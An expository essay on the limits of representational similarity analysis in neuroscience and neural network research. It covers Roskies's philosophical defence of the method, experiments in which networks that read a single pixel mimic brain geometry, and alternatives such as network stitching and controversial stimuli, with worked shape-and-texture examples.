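The philosopher Adina Roskies (2021) accepts that RSA doesn't show whether the brain uses the information, but argues that it still gives some evidence of representation. She points out that the word "representation" is ambiguous. A point in a "representational space" is a representation in a mathematical sense, but it takes further argument to show that the brain state it describes is a representation in the psychological sense.

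Voxel values cannot be the vehicles of representation, because they are measurements and cause nothing in the brain. The real vehicles must be groups of neurons whose activity produces the differences between voxels. Roskies calls the voxel patterns "proxy vehicles" because they indicate where researchers should look for the real ones. She calls the representations researchers infer from these patterns "provisional".

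One of her main examples compares people and monkeys. Kriegeskorte and other colleagues (2008) measured responses to the same 92 pictures in the inferior temporal cortex of both species, using fMRI in people and single-neuron recordings in monkeys. In both species, the distances were larger between living and non-living things than between narrower categories, such as faces and bodies. Roskies takes the match as a reason, though not a conclusive one, to apply findings from monkey neurons to the human brain, where researchers can rarely record from single neurons.

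fMRI averages over so many neurons that it is surprising for its geometry to match that of the neurons themselves. Roskies suggests that neurons with similar preferences tend to lie near one another, which would preserve the distances. This is plausible for broad categories, but it fails for face identity in some macaque face patches. An fMRI matrix from those patches could place two faces close together even though the neurons clearly distinguish them.

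RSA can also show how responses change between stages of processing. Responses to faces don't cluster in early visual cortex, but they do in the inferior temporal cortex. At a later stage, the distances between responses to individual faces stay the same when the faces turn. Roskies infers that the brain computes identity independently of viewpoint somewhere between these stages. Comparing stages is more informative than a single score because it suggests what the intervening computation achieves.

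She also describes how geometry might reveal a misrepresentation. Suppose a region's responses to animals are arranged by how dangerous the animals are, and one person's response to a mouse lies among the responses to lions and bears. If the mouse's position is normal in other regions, the person may have misrepresented it as dangerous. Fearful behaviour towards mice would strengthen this interpretation. A single misplaced response would not be enough to establish it, since noise could produce the same pattern.

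Roskies thinks RSA's biggest failure is that it provides no evidence about use, because it doesn't include even a proxy for the later stage that reads the information. She suggests connecting the geometry to behaviour, as Charest and colleagues (2014) did. They scanned the inferior temporal cortex while people looked at familiar and unfamiliar objects. The geometries were similar across people, but individual differences in geometry predicted differences in how similar people judged the familiar objects to be.

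This is better evidence than an average match across a group, because a property of the pictures can't by itself explain why two people judge the same pictures differently. But, as with the behavioural tests described earlier, the region might hold only a copy of the information people use to make their judgements.

Roskies compares RSA with an experiment on mental rotation. Shepard and Metzler (1971) asked people whether two drawings showed the same three-dimensional object or mirror images. Response times increased linearly with the angle between the objects, whether the rotation was in the plane of the picture or in depth. Psychologists concluded that people rotate a three-dimensional mental representation, although response times don't show which neurons are its vehicle. Roskies argues that the evidence from RSA is no weaker, and that it at least indicates where in the brain the vehicle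 might be.

The comparison with Shepard and Metzler's mental rotation experiments is a good answer to anyone who rejects RSA merely because the representational vehicles are hidden. It helps less in showing that a system uses the geometry RSA finds. Shepard and Metzler inferred the representation to explain how long people took on each trial, and they controlled the angle of rotation themselves. Roskies acknowledges that most uses of RSA make no such link to behaviour.

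### Same distances, different content

Philosophers were debating whether geometry can establish content before neuroscientists adopted RSA, and *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* traces the method to that debate in the 1990s. Paul Churchland proposed comparing two people's concepts by their positions in the space of possible brain activity. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that no two brains have the same neurons and connections, so the positions aren't comparable. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell then showed that researchers could compare networks by the relative positions within each one, which is the central idea of RSA.

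Churchland considered the objection answered, but Fodor and Lepore replied that identical geometries can have different meanings. Suppose one person represents a dog as low on size and medium on speed, and another represents it as low on usefulness and medium on furriness. The dog has the same position in both spaces, but the two people represent different things about it.

A similar problem arises in vision research. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, note that many image-recognition networks classify pictures by shortcuts such as texture, while people rely mainly on shape. Yet the geometry of these networks correlates well with that of the human and monkey inferior temporal cortex.

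Two systems can have matching geometry even though they respond to different features. Suppose system A responds with 0 to spheres and 1 to cubes, and ignores texture. System B responds with 0 to smooth objects and 1 to rough ones, and ignores shape. The first set of stimuli consists of two smooth spheres and two rough cubes. Both systems respond 0, 0, 1, 1, so their dissimilarity matrices are identical and have a correlation of 1.

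The second set is a smooth sphere, a rough sphere, a smooth cube and a rough cube. System A still responds 0, 0, 1, 1, but system B now responds 0, 1, 0, 1. These are the distances:

| Pair | System A (shape) | System B (texture) |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth sphere and rough sphere | 0 | 1 |
| Smooth sphere and smooth cube | 1 | 0 |
| Smooth sphere and rough cube | 1 | 1 |
| Rough sphere and smooth cube | 1 | 1 |
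| Rough sphere and rough cube | 1 | 0 |
| Smooth cube and rough cube | 0 | 1 |

The correlation falls to −0.5, although neither system has changed. It is negative because there is only one object of each kind, so any two objects with the same shape must differ in texture, not because shape and texture are opposites. With four objects of each kind, the correlation would be −0.07.

This resembles the problem of living and small things in decoding, but RSA has some extra protection. A texture that perfectly predicts an object's category can make a decoding result misleading, but it produces a high RSA score only if the distances between textures match the distances between shapes. Suppose that dogs, cats and ships have the values 0, 1 and 5 on a scale of shape, and 0, 5 and 1 on a scale of texture. Either feature identifies the category perfectly, but dogs and cats are the closest pair in shape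 and the farthest apart in texture, and the rank correlation between the two sets of distances is −1. RSA is misleading only if there is a second-order confound, which is a feature whose distances also match.

### Networks that read a single pixel

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2023), the same researchers tested whether such confounds can produce high scores. They began with two functions, one based on the straight-line distance between stimuli and the other on the angle between them, measured from the origin. In one set of stimuli, the two categories were centred at (1, 8) and (8, 1), 9.9 apart and at an angle of 76 degrees. In the other set, the centres were (1, 1) and (8, 8), also 9.9 apart but in the same direction from the origin. The two functions' geometries were highly correlated for the first set and weakly correlated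 for the second.

Dujmović and colleagues call a high score between systems that process their input differently a "mimic effect". When the score between the same two systems changes with the stimuli, they call it a "modulation effect".

They then trained an image-recognition network called VGG-16 on photographs in ten categories. They trained other copies of the network on the same photographs with a single pixel added to each, in a location that indicated the category. These copies learned to rely entirely on the pixel, classifying photographs perfectly with it but little better than chance without it. The normally trained network performed equally well either way.

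In one version, the researchers chose the pixel locations so that the distances between them matched the distances between categories in the normal network. On marked photographs, the pixel-reading network's RSA score with the normal network was about as high as the score between two normal networks. Its score was much lower when the distances between pixels were unrelated or inversely related to those between categories in the normal network. It was also low when the researchers removed the pixels.

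Two further experiments used brain recordings as the target. For macaques, the marks were patches of five by five pixels, because the dataset was smaller and the networks struggled to learn from a single pixel:

| Target | Categories | How the researchers placed the marks | Score with marks present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal network | 10 | To match the network's distances | About the same as between two normal networks |
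| Macaque inferior temporal cortex | 8 | To match the distances in the monkeys' activity | No significant difference from a normal network's score |
| Human inferior temporal cortex | 6 | By the hierarchy of categories | No significant difference from a normal network's score |

*Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* reports the tests behind the last two results (p = 0.38 for macaques and 0.65 for people). When the researchers compared all 3,200 pictures in the macaque experiment individually instead of averaging each category, the patch-reading network scored higher than the normal one.

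The macaque result shows only that a mimic is possible, because the researchers used the monkeys' brain data to choose the patch locations. The monkeys had seen the pictures without the patches. The result for people is more worrying because the researchers didn't use brain data to place the pixels. They put the pixels for living things near one another and far from those for non-living things, then arranged faces, bodies, humans and animals within the living group. Random locations gave a significantly lower score.

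Any feature that follows the same hierarchy might therefore match the brain about as well as a normal network does. This is plausible for features of real photographs, because dogs resemble cats more than they resemble ships in colour and texture as well as shape.

Dujmović and colleagues call the error of inferring similar mechanisms from a high score "not just possible but also probable". Their experiments don't establish that it is probable, because the researchers introduced the confound themselves. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that such confounds produced the matches in earlier studies. But the experiments show that a match with a six-category hierarchy is weak evidence for any particular account of vision. If a network that reads one pixel scores as well as a network that recognises objects, the score is no reason to prefer either as a model of the brain.

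There is some evidence of a real confound in a related method. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) studied Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks partly by how well they predict neural activity. Using the same recordings of macaque inferior temporal cortex, they found that a good part of the networks' predictive success came from the backgrounds of the pictures, not the objects. The study tested prediction, not RSA, but it shows that networks can match the brain's responses to a shared set of pictures for unexpected reasons. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021) also found that the match between the geometries of networks and human brains depends on which pictures researchers use.

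One reply is that the geometry is the representation. On the view philosophers call holism, a state gets its content from its relations to the system's other states, so two systems with matching distances represent things alike by definition. The single-pixel network would then share the normal network's representations. But holists have to specify the stimuli, since the match disappears when the pixels are removed. And many neuroscientists want to know whether the brain recognises an object by its shape or its texture, a difference that doesn't count under this definition.

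### Same function, different distances

In an artificial network, researchers can check directly whether systems that do the same thing have the same geometry. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, answered this mathematically for networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps. Such a network multiplies its input x by a table of weights W₁ to get its hidden activations, and multiplies those by W₂ to get its output:

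output = W₂W₁x

Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible transformation, changes the hidden activations but leaves the output the same, because Q⁻¹ undoes Q.

Suppose two networks must output both the shape and the texture of the four crossed objects, each as 0 or 1. The first multiplies shape by 10 in its hidden layer and leaves texture alone, so a rough cube produces 10 and 1. Its output weights then divide the shape signal by 10. The second network scales texture instead of shape in the same way, so a rough cube produces 1 and 10. Both networks output 1 and 1 for the rough cube, and their outputs also match for the other three objects. Yet the distances between objects in one hidden layer correlate at −0.49 with those in the other.

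If the researcher correlates the ranks of the distances instead, the score for the same two networks is +0.5. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) warns that similarity measures often give conflicting results and are not interchangeable.

Braun and colleagues show that the geometry of a network's hidden responses can be almost arbitrary. Their example network learns where items belong in a hierarchy of categories. They chose weights that arranged the hidden responses to the items in the shape of an elephant while keeping the output correct. A researcher who looked only at the distances between those responses would find a clear structure unrelated to the hierarchy.

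Conversely, two networks can have identical geometry but different outputs. This happens if their hidden layers respond identically to shape and texture, but one network reports only shape and the other only texture.

Similar distances can also hide a difference in content when one feature dominates the activity. Suppose that two networks share an easy feature that switches one unit between +3 and −3. Each also has a second unit that switches between +1 and −1, depending on a hard feature that differs between the networks. Across a large set of stimuli in which every combination of features is equally common, the two networks' squared distances between stimuli correlate at 0.99. This correlation comes almost entirely from the easy feature, even if the hard features matter just as much to the networks' outputs.

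### When function constrains geometry

Braun and colleagues found that when a network has to keep its weights as small as possible, the distances between its responses to different items become unique and reflect the task and its data. The responses can still rotate as a group, but they can no longer take an arbitrary shape, such as an elephant.

Making the network robust to noise in its weights restricted the geometry in this way, but making it robust to noise in its input or making it perform well on new data did not.

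The example with shape and texture suggests why. The first network's shape unit has an activation of 10 for a cube and an output weight of 0.1. If noise raises that weight by 0.05, the output becomes 1.5 instead of 1. With the same noise, a network with an activation of 1 and a weight of 1 would produce 1.05. A wasteful or lopsided geometry can therefore give the right output but leave it vulnerable to small errors in the weights.

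Braun and colleagues conclude that matching geometry may reflect shared computational advantages and not just shared behaviour. This gives some support to comparisons with the brain, since synapses are unlikely to keep their strengths exactly constant. But the mathematical results apply to simple linear networks, and only simulations support them in nonlinear ones. This work doesn't show how tightly noise constrains a particular brain region.

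### Stitching two networks together

Stitching is a more direct way to compare what networks can do with their activations. A researcher connects the early layers of network A to the later layers of network B with a small new layer, and trains only that layer. If the combined network performs about as well as B, B's later layers can use the information in A's activations.

Stitching is a stricter test of usability than probing because part of a working network has to use the activity, rather than a classifier that the researcher trained to read it. Stitching can also succeed where RSA fails. In the example with shape and texture, the new layer only has to divide the first network's shape signal by 10 and multiply its texture signal by 10. The second network's output weights then work perfectly, even though the two networks' distances have a correlation of −0.49.

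However, success doesn't show that A's own later layers use the same information, because B's later layers could rely on information that A's don't use. The new layer also has to be simple, as a probe does, or it could compute the answer itself.

Stitching is vulnerable to confounds too. Suppose that A tracks texture, B classifies objects by shape, and the researcher trains the new layer on smooth spheres and rough cubes. The layer can pass A's texture signal to B as a shape signal, and the combined network will classify these objects correctly. On all four combinations of shape and texture, it will classify the rough sphere as a cube and the smooth cube as a sphere, so its accuracy will fall to 50%.

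*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) connects geometry to function by treating representational similarity as functional similarity on the most demanding task, reconstructing the entire input. Two systems that are similar in this sense must also be similar on any task whose answer depends only on the input. Similarity on one task does not imply representational similarity, because two systems can preserve everything needed for that task while discarding different irrelevant details.

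This is compatible with Braun and colleagues' finding that networks with the same geometry can have different functions, because "function" means different things in the two works. For Braun and colleagues, it is the output a network actually produces. In the later work, it is what a suitable reader could obtain from the activations. Matching activations can guarantee that the same information is available in both systems without guaranteeing that both use it in the same way.

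### Stimuli that separate the hypotheses

A high RSA score is strong evidence for a hypothesis only if the alternatives predict a lower one. With smooth spheres and rough cubes, a region that tracks shape and a region that tracks texture would both match a network that tracks shape, so the score can't distinguish them. With the four crossed objects, the researcher can build one matrix for shape and another for texture, and compare the region with both. Without noise, the correlations would be:

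| What the region tracks | Match with shape matrix | Match with texture matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Only shape | 1 | −0.5 |
| Only texture | −0.5 | 1 |
| Both equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Dujmović and colleagues think this kind of comparison is a good use of RSA, because each matrix corresponds to a clear hypothesis. The comparison is harder to interpret when the second matrix comes from a deep network, because nobody knows exactly which features determine its distances. They recommend a wider variety of pictures and controlled experiments. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers must manipulate the pictures to remove confounds, and note that networks with high RSA scores fail to explain the results of most psychological experiments on vision.

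Natural photographs have too many features for an experiment to vary them all independently. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) suggested the more practical approach of using "controversial stimuli", for which rival models make conflicting predictions. If one network's geometry still matches the brain's on pictures chosen to separate it from its rivals, a confound that all the networks share can't explain its advantage, although some other feature that only this network tracks could.

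With stimuli like these, a high score supports the claim that two systems make similar distinctions, and give them similar relative weight, over the range of things tested. If the researcher has also measured the noise, the distances show how well a linear decoder with access to the whole population could make each distinction. In Baker and colleagues' levels, this is evidence of usable information. Showing that the system uses that information still requires a link to behaviour or an intervention.

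A low score is harder to interpret, because the systems may track different features or may track the same features but weight them differently, as the two networks with a correlation of −0.49 do. Decoding each feature separately would distinguish these cases. Shape and texture are both perfectly decodable from either of those networks, whereas shape can't be decoded from a system that responds only to texture, as long as every shape appears with every texture.
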